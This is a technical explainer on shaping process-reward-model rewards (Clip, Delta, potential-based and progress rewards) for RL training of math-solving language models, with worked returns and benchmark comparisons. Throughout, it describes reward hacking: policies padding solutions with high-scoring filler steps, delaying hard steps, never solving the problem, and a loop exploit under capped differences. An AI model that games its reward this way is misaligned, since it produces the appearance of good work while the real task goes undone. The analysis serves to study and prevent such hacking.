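At $\eta = 0$, every step gets zero reward and the PRM has no effect on training. At $\eta = 1$, every step that scores less than 1 gets a negative reward, so each extra step reduces the return, however sound it is. In the eight-step example, all eight steps get zero reward at a threshold of 0.1, including the step that reads "ready". Their total reward is −1.05 at a threshold of 0.5 and −2.43 at 0.95.

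A threshold that is too low leaves errors unpenalised, while one that is too high penalises sound steps and reduces the reward for long solutions most. At a threshold of 0.95, a ten-step solution in which every step scores 0.85 loses 1.0, while a four-step solution with the same scores loses 0.4. At a threshold of 0.7, neither solution loses any reward.

The training labels make a given threshold more lenient than it looks. With eight continuations per step, a PRM that predicted its labels perfectly would score a step at $1 - (1 - v)^8$, where $v$ is the completer's chance of success on each try. Setting this equal to the threshold gives the lowest chance of success that escapes a penalty:

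$$v = 1 - (1 - \eta)^{1/8}$$

For $\eta = 0.7$ this is about 14%, so a mistake is not penalized if the completer can recover from it one time in seven. Increasing $\eta$ to 0.95 raises the figure only to about 31%.

Conversely, a sound step on a hard problem can be penalized. If the completer has a 5% chance of solving a problem even after a good first step, that step would score about 0.34 and lose 0.36 at a threshold of 0.7. With a single threshold, equally good steps can therefore receive different rewards on easy and hard problems.

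Real PRMs do not predict their labels perfectly either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Save the Good Prefix*, 2026) point out that process rewards are often highly biased and that individual scores are hard to judge, because a step rarely has a well-defined true score. They use the PRM only to locate the first mistake in a wrong solution, a task with a clear right answer. Clip partly avoids this problem by ignoring differences above the threshold, but it still depends on where the threshold is and how far each lower score falls below it.

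Gao and colleagues report their reward weights, KL coefficient, learning rates and batch sizes, but not the value of $\eta$, and their paper links to no code for its rewards. They want most steps to get a reward of zero, so one way to choose $\eta$ is to score a sample of the policy's correct solutions and set $\eta$ below most of the step scores. The choice might need checking during training, because the scores change as the policy's writing changes.

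### A different kind of clipping in PPO

PPO's own clipping rule works on probabilities. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the solution, and let $A$ be the token's advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\, A\right)$$

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) gives 0.2 as the standard value of $\epsilon$ for PPO. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage was negative, it stops rewarding decreases below 0.08. The ratio itself can still leave the range, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains.

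PPO's clipping cannot prevent padding, because it does not change the advantages. If filler steps have positive advantages, PPO still makes them more likely, but in smaller increments. If each update multiplied a filler step's probability by 1.2, a step that started at 1% would pass 50% after 22 updates.

*Towards Better Training Signal* proposes another kind of clipping, which limits the advantages, whereas Clip changes the step rewards before the algorithm computes advantages from them.

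## Taking differences between neighbouring step scores

Clip stops filler steps from earning a positive reward, but its penalties still add up, so a solution's return depends on how many low-scoring steps it has. Delta, Gao and colleagues' other remedy, removes this dependence by subtracting the next step's score from each step's score. Almost all the scores then cancel when training adds up the rewards.

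### The Delta formula

With $r_k$ again standing for the PRM's raw score for step $k$, the Delta reward in a solution with $K$ steps is

$$d_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The second-to-last step keeps its whole score. Gao and colleagues drop the last step's score because the success reward is enough to guide the step that states the answer.

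Delta gives a step a negative reward when the next step scores higher, which looks odd when each reward is considered alone. The rewards only make sense when training adds them up from a given step to the end of the solution. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) also uses differences, but it rewards a step for improving the policy's average accuracy from that point.

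### Why the later scores cancel

For any step before the last, the return is

$$R_k = \alpha\left[(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \cdots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1}\right] + \text{Correct}(q, s)$$

The first pair of parentheses subtracts $r_{k+1}$ and the second adds it back. The same happens to every later score up to $r_{K-1}$, which the second-to-last step's own reward adds back. Only $r_k$ remains. The last step has no step reward, so its return is the success reward alone:

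$$R_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, r_k + \text{Correct}(q, s) & \text{if } k < K \\ \text{Correct}(q, s) & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The return from a step therefore depends on that step's score and the final answer, not on the scores or number of later steps.

Setting $k = 1$ gives the return of the whole solution, $\alpha r_1$ plus the success reward. With Gao and colleagues' weights and without the KL penalty, this return is between 5 and 6 for a right answer and between 0 and 1 for a wrong one. As with Clip, the upper bound holds whatever scores the PRM assigns. Delta also has a lower bound, which Clip lacks, so low step scores cannot cancel the reward for a right answer.

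### A five-step solution with three filler steps

Suppose a solution has the right answer and its five steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.92. The policy then inserts three filler steps, each scoring 0.93, after the third step, and the other scores stay the same. The table shows the Delta rewards for both versions. The original five steps have the same returns in both.

| Step | PRM score | Delta reward, original | Delta reward, padded | Return |
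|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.90 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.13 | 5.80 |
| Filler | 0.93 | – | 0.00 | 5.93 |
| Filler | 0.93 | – | 0.00 | 5.93 |
| Filler | 0.93 | – | 0.08 | 5.93 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 5.85 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

Under the raw scores, the padding would raise the solution's total return from 9.42 to 12.21. Under Delta, the return stays at 5.95. The third step's reward falls by 0.08 because a higher-scoring step now follows it, and the last filler step's reward of 0.08 offsets this drop.

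If the three filler steps come after step 5, the first four steps again gain nothing. Step 5 is no longer the last step, so its return now includes its own score and rises from 5.00 to 5.92.

### When the cancellation fails

The scores cancel only if training adds up the rewards without changing them. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about a related design that rewards each change in a model's progress through a graph of subgoals. Those rewards also cancel in the simplest version, but they warn that discounting, normalisation within a group and limits on the size of each difference can each stop the rewards from cancelling.

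Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ applied at each step, the step-score part of Delta's return becomes

$$r_k - (1 - \gamma)\sum_{i=k+1}^{K-1} \gamma^{\,i-k-1}\, r_i$$

so later steps slightly reduce the return of earlier ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten later steps scored 0.9 reduce it by about 0.09.

GRPO-style normalisation can matter more. The five Delta rewards in the original solution average 0.19. If that were the average for the whole group, GRPO would subtract 0.19 from every reward before rescaling. Each extra step would then lower the solution's total, so training would favour solutions with fewer steps. This is an inference from the formulas, and the effect does not apply to PPO, which Gao and colleagues used with Delta.

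### What each step learns from

A training algorithm of this kind adjusts the policy token by token. As Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, each update multiplies a token's gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would make the token more likely, by that token's credit. The effect of Delta on learning therefore depends on the return at each step as well as the total for the solution. Gao and colleagues derive the update for Delta, which in the notation used here is

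$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\left(s^{(k)} \mid q, p^{(k-1)}\right) R_k$$

With raw scores, $R_k$ includes the score of every later step, so an early step gets credit for all the padding after it. With Delta, each step's return depends only on its own score and the final answer. If a solution goes wrong at step four, the first three steps still lose the success reward, but a low score for step four does not reduce their returns further.

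Delta depends on the update for each step ignoring rewards from earlier steps. In the original solution, step 4 lowers the reward of step 3 by 0.85, but that loss does not count in step 4's return. If training instead gave every step the solution's total reward, the only PRM score left would be that of the first step. A policy could then earn all the available step reward with a good first step, and the PRM would not guide the rest of the solution.

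### The preference for safe steps

Delta stops step scores from accumulating, but if two steps have the same chance of success, the one with the higher score still has a higher return. The calculations below follow from the formulas, and Gao and colleagues did not test them.

Suppose the policy can write a filler step scored 0.98 or a hard but necessary step scored 0.80. Let $v_f$ be the chance of reaching the right answer after the filler step and $v_h$ the chance after the hard step. If neither is the last step, the expected returns are $0.98 + 5v_f$ and $0.80 + 5v_h$. The hard step has the higher return only if

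$$v_h - v_f > \frac{0.98 - 0.80}{5} = 0.036$$

The filler step therefore has the higher expected return unless it lowers the chance of success by more than 3.6 percentage points. If the chance is 60% after the hard step, it must be below 56.4% after the filler step for the hard step to have the higher return. PRM scores can differ by at most 1, so a difference of more than 20 percentage points in the chance of success always outweighs the difference in scores.

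A filler step will often lose less than 3.6 points, because the policy can still write the hard step next. The same choice then arises again, so the policy can put the hard step off repeatedly. Its total reward does not grow, but each filler step still has a higher return than the hard step would have had at that point. The length limit means that further delay eventually lowers the return. The KL penalty also limits the preference for filler. With a weight of 0.1, and looking at this one choice alone, an advantage of 0.18 would make the filler step about six times as likely relative to the hard step as it is in the reference model.

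Dropping the last step's score adds a small incentive to keep writing. Once the solution has stated a correct answer, stopping gives a return of 5. If the policy instead writes two more filler steps scored 0.93, the first of them has a return of 5.93. The gain never exceeds 1, however many steps follow, but it is available each time the policy could stop. If the last step kept its score, the later scores would still cancel and most of this incentive would disappear. Training with Delta remained stable in Gao and colleagues' runs, so neither incentive was strong enough to cause a collapse there.

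Evidence from another training scheme suggests that policies do learn to favour high-scoring steps. *Stop Summation* describes a policy that learned to write preliminary thinking and never solve the problem. In one wrong solution from training, the three thinking steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99 on a scale that included negative values. The six solution steps scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Summing all nine scores gave the first thinking step a return of 2.54. Delta would reduce this to 0.97, but the thinking steps would still have some of the highest returns in the solution.

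Delta also keeps the PRM's mistakes about correctness. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because correct steps outnumber incorrect ones in their training data. If a wrong step scores 0.90 and a right one 0.80, the wrong step has the higher return unless it lowers the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. Most real errors will lower it by more than that, so the success reward should correct this kind of mistake more reliably than it discourages filler.

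### Clip first, then Delta

Gao and colleagues also combined the two remedies, and the combination had the best greedy accuracy of the reward designs they compared on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. They apply Clip to each score and then take differences between the clipped scores. With $c_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\, 0)$, the rewards are $c_k - c_{k+1}$ for the earlier steps, $c_{K-1}$ for the second-to-last and 0 for the last. The same cancellation gives

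$$R_k = \alpha \min(r_k - \eta,\, 0) + \text{Correct}(q, s) \quad \text{for } k < K$$

Suppose a solution makes a mistake at its third step and ends with a wrong answer. The table compares the return from each step under the four rules, using 0.7 as an example threshold.

| Step | PRM score | Raw scores | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.75 | −1.20 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
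| 2 | 0.90 | 1.80 | −1.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.90 | −1.20 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.90 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under Clip alone, the two sound steps have the same return as the mistake, because their returns include the later penalties. Delta prevents this. It also limits the total penalty. At this threshold, the return from any step is between 4.3 and 5 if the answer is right and between −0.7 and 0 if it is wrong.

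Adding Delta weakens the pressure to give up after a mistake. In the earlier example, where a policy needs three more steps to correct an error, continuing was worthwhile under Clip alone only if the chance of success was above 30%. Delta lowers this threshold to 10%, because only the first step's penalty of 0.5 counts against continuing.

Clip reduces the preference for safe steps. At a threshold of 0.7, the scores of the filler step (0.98) and the hard step (0.80) both become 0, so the choice between them depends only on the final answer. Clip also removes the incentive to keep writing after the answer, because another step can no longer have a return above 5. If a solution's first step scores above the threshold, the solution's step rewards add up to zero, which would largely avoid the bias towards fewer steps under GRPO's normalisation.

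These benefits depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the hard step would lose 0.15 and the filler step nothing, so training would still favour the filler step unless it lowered the chance of success by more than 3 percentage points. On a very hard problem, where a sound first step might score only 0.34, a threshold of 0.7 would give a high-scoring filler step an advantage of 0.36, equivalent to a 7.2-percentage-point difference in the chance of success.

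The order of Clip and Delta also matters. The correct solution in the five-step example has Delta rewards of 0.05, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.85 before its last step. Applying Clip to these differences with a threshold of 0.7 would change them to −0.65, −0.60, −0.75 and 0. They would add up to −2.0 even though every step scored at least 0.80, and the total would be lower still for a longer solution.

Milder limits on the differences can bring back an exploit. Chen and colleagues cap each change in progress at 0.3 in either direction in most of their experiments. Suppose a model undoes 0.6 of its progress in one step and restores it in two steps of 0.3. The loss counts as only 0.3, but the gains count in full. The model therefore ends where it started with an extra reward of 0.3, and it could repeat the loop. They do not report this exploit, but it follows from their formula. Clipping the scores before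 taking differences avoids it, because each clipped score subtracted in one reward is added back in full in another.

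## How capped and differenced rewards did in tests

Gao and colleagues tested Clip and Delta on their hand-made padded solutions and then in full training runs.

### Returns of the padded solutions

Gao and colleagues subtracted the return of each original solution from the return of its padded version, so a positive difference means that padding raises the return. Padding with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step did not increase the return under either Clip or Delta. Clip lowered the return, while under Delta the difference should be about zero, so Delta removes the reward for padding without ranking the original higher.

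Gao and colleagues compared these results with two older remedies. Length normalisation divides each score by the number of steps:

$$r(q, p^{(k)}) = \frac{1}{K}\, r_{\text{process}}(q, p^{(k)})$$

The step rewards then add up to the average score, which can't exceed 1. But padding still raises this total if the filler scores above the average. For example, three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.77. If the policy adds six copies of a correct final sentence, each scoring 0.95, the average rises to 0.89. This would explain why enough copies of the last sentence scored higher than the original in Gao and colleagues' test.

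Dividing by the number of steps can also lead to solutions with too few steps. *ScalePRM* reports policies that put a whole solution into a single step, because one correct step out of one earns the full score. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, subtract a fixed amount from the average if a solution has only one step or too many. They use the result to choose training examples, not as a reward.

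The other remedy is a length penalty:

$$r(q, p^{(k)}) = r_{\text{process}}(q, p^{(k)}) - k\, c_{\text{penalty}}$$

Gao and colleagues describe this as a constant penalty for each step, but their formula multiplies the constant by the step number, so the tenth step loses ten times as much as the first. With a constant penalty of 0.01, a filler step scored 0.93 always adds 0.92 to the reward, and the total can grow without limit. Under the formula, the same step adds 0.43 as the 50th step and subtracts 0.01 as the 94th, so padding eventually stops raising the reward. But by then the total for a solution made of such steps would be about 43, far more than the 5 for a right answer. A larger constant would stop the padding sooner but would also penalize long, sound solutions. At 0.1, a ten-step solution would lose 5.5 in total.

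Gao and colleagues do not report the constant they used, but it did not stop any of the three kinds of padding from raising the return. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) identifies another weakness of additive length penalties in GRPO, which let a policy raise its reward by changing the length of its solutions even when the main reward gives it little to learn from. It proposes multiplying the main reward by a length factor instead, so that a solution whose answer earns no reward gains nothing from being short.

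### Training on one small model

Gao and colleagues then added Clip and Delta to their training runs on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. They did not include length normalisation or the length penalty in this comparison. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set.

| Added to the success reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
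| Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |
| Normalised scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Normalised scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |

Training stayed stable to the end with Clip, Delta and the two combined, but collapsed with raw scores. This is the paper's clearest result, and the ranking of the three methods is much less certain. Clip, for instance, had the highest sampled accuracy but slightly lower greedy accuracy than the success reward alone.

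The last two rows use GRPO's normalisation of step scores, which subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Accuracy held up at first, then fell sharply from the third epoch. Gao and colleagues do not explain the delay, but the way normalisation works may explain it. If the scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a filler step scored 0.93 gets a reward of +0.92, almost the same as its raw score, while a step scored 0.12 gets −2.32. Normalisation therefore discourages obvious nonsense but still rewards filler that scores well. As such filler spreads, the average rises and the standard deviation shrinks, so tiny differences in score produce large rewards.

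Part of the problem is that training adds up the normalised scores of all later steps. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses the same normalisation but applies each score only to its own step. Extra steps then can't increase the credit of earlier ones, though an unnecessary step with an above-average score still gets a positive signal.

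### Whether the stability carries over to GRPO

Training can still be unstable with a bounded return if the algorithm rescales rewards afterwards. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents with GRPO, mainly on simulated household tasks and online shopping. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next and received 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These rewards cancel when added up, much as Delta's do, so they could change an episode's return by at most 0.1, compared with the 10 earned for completing a household task.

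All eleven runs that kept this reward under GRPO's full normalisation collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Wang traces the collapse to groups in which every attempt fails. The success reward is then the same for every attempt, so the small step rewards can account for most of the variation, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them to full size. The division also cancels their coefficient, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help. When Wang removed only that division, performance returned to the level reached without the step reward.

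This experiment did not use mathematics problems, Delta or a process reward model (PRM). But it weakens the argument that Delta is safe because its return has an upper bound. Gao and colleagues' evidence of stability also comes only from PPO. One possible adjustment is to normalise step scores, success rewards and formatting rewards separately, as Wang and colleagues do in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*. They report higher accuracy than GRPO in every setting they tried, though they combine this with two other changes.

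### Six models, with and without step rewards

Gao and colleagues' main table compares models trained with Clip and Delta to untrained ones. Their appendix also compares them to models trained on the success reward alone, which is a more informative comparison. The table below gives MATH accuracy with the success reward alone, then with both remedies added.

| Model (all "Instruct" versions) | Greedy accuracy | Change | Sampled accuracy | Change |
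|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58 → 31.44 | +0.86 | 27.05 → 28.20 | +1.15 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26 → 70.94 | +0.68 | 66.29 → 68.13 | +1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34 → 76.78 | +0.44 | 74.22 → 74.63 | +0.41 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14 → 60.54 | +0.40 | 56.39 → 58.17 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42 → 76.00 | −0.42 | 73.12 → 74.09 | +0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16 → 83.38 | +0.22 | 79.95 → 81.22 | +1.27 |

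The gains average 0.36 points in greedy accuracy and 1.24 points in sampled accuracy. MATH's standard test set has 5,000 problems, and nearly all the greedy scores are multiples of 0.02 points, as they should be with that number. At an accuracy of 30%, the standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{5000}} \approx 0.0065$$

or 0.65 points. The largest greedy gain, 0.86 points, amounts to 43 more problems solved. Because both models answer the same problems, the error in the difference depends on how often only one of them is right. If that happens on 15% of the problems, the standard error of the difference is about 0.55 points, so even the largest greedy gain could be chance.

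This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and Gao and colleagues do not report repeated runs. Their experiments with batch size give a rough idea of its size. With the success reward alone, a different mix of questions and solutions in each batch gave Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct a greedy accuracy of 30.66%, one fewer correct answer in 5,000 problems than with Delta. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a larger batch raised greedy accuracy by 1.08 points, more than Clip and Delta added for any model.

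The evidence for a gain in sampled accuracy is stronger, because sampled accuracy rose for all six models. If step rewards made no difference and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of all six rising would be 1 in 64. The comparisons are not fully independent, since the models are closely related and share training questions and test problems, but a real gain of about a point still seems likely. On GSM8K the gains were smaller, between 0 and 0.83 points.

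Gao and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a MATH problem was right. Adding Clip and Delta changed this by between −0.18 and +0.44 percentage points. The step rewards therefore seem to have made right answers more frequent on problems the models could already solve sometimes, without enabling them to solve many new ones. Gao and colleagues write that the combination improved every measure on every model except the greedy accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, but their figures contain other exceptions. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the 16-attempt score fell from 83.40% to 83.22%, and greedy accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.72% to 87.64%.

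Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct showed the most striking improvement in the main table. Its sampled accuracy on MATH rose from 52.76% to 81.22%, but training on the success reward alone had already raised it to 79.95%. Before training, the model tended to produce strange characters when it sampled tokens at random, while its greedy accuracy was already 83.30% and hardly changed with training. Reinforcement learning mostly corrected this sampling fault, which it could do without step rewards.

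### Later comparisons

These results date from 2024 and cover only models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Newer models have saturated both GSM8K and MATH. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the success reward alone and reached 88.5% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Gao and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.38% on the full test set. A gain of less than a point on these problems is weak evidence about harder ones.

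Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original failure in *Linking Process to Outcome* when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM scores without a success reward. The reward climbed quickly while the solutions became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. They did not include Clip or Delta in their comparison of remedies, but they did include a reward that, like Clip, puts an upper limit on what each step can earn. Each step earns the logarithm of the estimated probability that it is sound, given that the earlier steps were, so no step can earn more than zero. Combined with a success reward, this reached 80.4% on the 500-problem subset, compared with 76.2% for the success reward alone. The difference of 21 problems reflects a differently trained reward model as well as the upper limit.

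Length normalisation has had more follow-up than Clip or Delta, usually as a baseline. Liu and colleagues tested a reward that gives 80% of the weight to the average step score and 20% to the final answer. Across eight benchmarks, it did worse than the success reward alone on all three of their models:

| Model | Success reward alone | With averaged step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% |
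| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% |

The weights may explain part of this. A wrong solution with an average step score of 0.9 earns 0.72, while a correct one with an average of 0.6 earns 0.68. With Gao and colleagues' weights of 1 and 5, a correct solution would always earn more than a wrong one.

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) had more mixed results in *PRPO* when they added the average step score to the success reward. On the same 500 problems, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 69.8% to 71.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also gave the larger model between 8 and 128 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The average share of problems solved fell from 53.3% to 38.0%, though the competition has only 30 problems, so each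 is worth 3.3 percentage points. Running the PRM increased the time for each training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds, although Liu and colleagues measured an increase of only about 10% in their system.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing a cap by itself. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K with the learned step rewards limited to various ranges. Accuracy varied between 52% and 58% with no clear pattern, and training with no limits also reached 58%. Unlike Clip, this method does not subtract a threshold. Its reward model also keeps learning during training, which may make it harder for the Llama model to keep exploiting the same flaw.

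Direct replications may be lacking partly because researchers became less interested in process rewards. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) observes that interest declined once training on final answers alone produced strong results.

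## Paying for progress, and shaping that keeps the best solution best

Clip and Delta limit what step scores can add to a return, but both can still change which step is best to write. Under Delta, for example, a high-scoring filler step can have a higher expected return than a harder step that is slightly more likely to lead to the right answer. Long before they trained language models, reinforcement learning researchers faced the general problem of adding rewards to speed up learning, which they call reward shaping, without changing which behaviour is best.

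### Riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

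Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1. Each round trip then earns 1, so without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth long enough earns more than one that goes straight to the goal. Filler steps work the same way, since each earns a small positive reward without advancing the solution.

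Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this by rewarding only changes in a potential $\Phi$, a number that the designer assigns to each state. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the positions in Klassen's row have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now loses 3. The bonuses from a round trip cancel, and the trip costs 2, exactly as it did before shaping. Without discounting, the same is true of any loop, because it ends at the potential where it began.

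The best policy also stays the same. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the highest expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the shaping rewards along a path are added up, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first remains, so the new value of the action is

$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted amount depends on the state, not the action, so every action in that state loses the same amount and their ranking does not change. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for the returns of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of added reward has this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the task.

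In tasks that end, the potential must also be set to zero at the end of every episode. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), who credit this condition to a 2017 paper by Grzes, explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the potential of the final state otherwise stays in the sum, so the agent could gain by choosing actions that lead to a final state with a high potential. For example, a language model whose potential was a PRM score could earn up to 1 extra by ending its solution with a sentence that the PRM scores highly.

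### Delta compared with a potential

To apply this to mathematics, let the potential of a solution prefix be its PRM score, with a potential of zero once the solution is finished and no discounting. Step $k$ then earns $r_k - r_{k-1}$, its own score minus the previous one, and the return from step $k$ is

$$\text{Correct}(q, s) - \alpha\, r_{k-1}$$

where $r_0$ is the PRM's score for the question alone. The policy has already written step $k-1$, so nothing it does at step $k$ can change the subtracted score.

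Delta gives step $k$ the reward $r_k - r_{k+1}$, so it takes its difference in the other direction and one step later. If the potential is $-r_k$ instead of $r_k$, step $k+1$ earns $r_k - r_{k+1}$, the same reward that Delta gives to step $k$. Delta is therefore a potential-based reward that arrives one step early. This shift is enough to lose the guarantee, because Gao and colleagues proved that the return from step $k$ under Delta is $\alpha r_k + \text{Correct}(q, s)$, and $r_k$ depends on the step the policy has just chosen.

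In the earlier example, a filler step scored 0.98 and a hard step scored 0.80. Delta gives the filler step an initial advantage of 0.18. A potential-based reward subtracts the same $r_{k-1}$ from both scores, and the better choice is whichever step is more likely to lead to the right answer.

This protection also limits how much a PRM can guide training. In a method that learns from complete returns, subtracting the same number from the return of every possible next step changes how noisy the updates are, but not their average. A PRM used this way can help training by reducing noise, but it cannot push the policy towards the steps it scores highly. Delta does push the policy towards those steps, so it provides more guidance but also lets the PRM's mistakes affect training more.

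### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues also base rewards on differences, but they do want step rewards to influence which steps the policy prefers. They reward each step for its progress, which is the prover's chance of solving the problem after the step minus its chance before. A step that restates the question or repeats earlier work gets roughly zero reward, not a penalty, which fits their view that a language model may need such steps.

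They illustrate the benefit of scoring progress rather than absolute chance of success with a search that can keep only a few unfinished solutions. One candidate step lowers its solution's chance of success by 0.05, while another raises its solution's chance by 0.20. Ranking by absolute chance keeps the harmful step because its solution was more promising before the step was taken.

In training, each step gets credit for its own progress and for the final answer, but not for the progress of later steps. If later progress were included, the intermediate terms would cancel, leaving 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the prover's chance of success before that step. This would only duplicate the success reward and subtract a number that the policy can no longer change.

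Since each step keeps its own progress, the guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not apply, and the preference for safe steps is the same as under Delta. Suppose the scores are the prover's chances of success, and the score before the choice is 0.95. The filler step makes progress of 0.03 and the hard step makes progress of −0.15, so the gap is still 0.18. Setlur and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the improvement from a single small update. The bound rises when the prover's progress values differ more between the policy's candidate steps, and falls when the prover and the policy disagree about which steps are good.

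The prover therefore needs to be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak prover fails from almost everywhere and a strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, so both see almost no progress in any step. Using the policy as its own prover gives the same update as the success reward alone. Setlur and colleagues recommend a prover that makes $K$ attempts with the policy and keeps the best one. If the policy's chance of success is $v$, this prover's chance is

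$$1 - (1 - v)^K$$

Suppose a useful step raises $v$ from 0.10 to 0.20. With $K = 4$, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.59, a gain of 0.25. With $K = 32$, it rises from 0.966 to 0.999, a gain of only 0.03. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, $K = 4$ worked best. A PRM trained on hard estimates from eight continuations roughly predicts the success of a prover with $K = 8$, so its scores also differ very little on easy problems.

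Setlur and colleagues trained 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models on progress rewards combined with an outcome reward. Accuracy rose by 11% and 15% over the starting models, and was more than 7% higher than with the outcome reward alone. Training also needed about one sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as training on the outcome reward alone. The policy soon became stronger than the provers, which stayed fixed, but it kept improving.

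These results contrast with those of the variant that taught a policy to open with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". That variant credited each step with the prover's absolute chance of success plus the policy's own, the same form as Delta's return. Setlur and colleagues point out that absolute chances and progress give identical updates if training can average over every possible next step. Real training uses only a few samples, and subtracting the chance of success before the step removes much of the noise. PPO's value model removes some of the same noise, which may be why Gao and colleagues' policy did not collapse under Delta, though neither group tested this.

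The verified stepwise rewards in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* also depend on changes in the chance of success, measured from the policy's own continuations. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as penalising ineffective steps as well as rewarding effective ones. The method therefore penalises repetition, but it may also penalise a check that finds nothing wrong.

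### A potential that can only fall

Zhang and colleagues derive the step rewards of their conditional reward model from a potential. Let $h(k)$ be the estimated probability that step $k$ goes wrong, given that all the earlier steps were sound. The probability that the solution is still sound after step $t$ is then

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \left(1 - h(k)\right)$$

The potential is $\log S(t)$, and the reward for step $t$ is the change in potential, $\log(1 - h(t))$. Each extra step multiplies $S$ by at most 1, so repetition can lower the potential but never raise it. If the model gives each filler step a 2% chance of going wrong, a hundred such steps reduce $S$ to 13% of its previous value.

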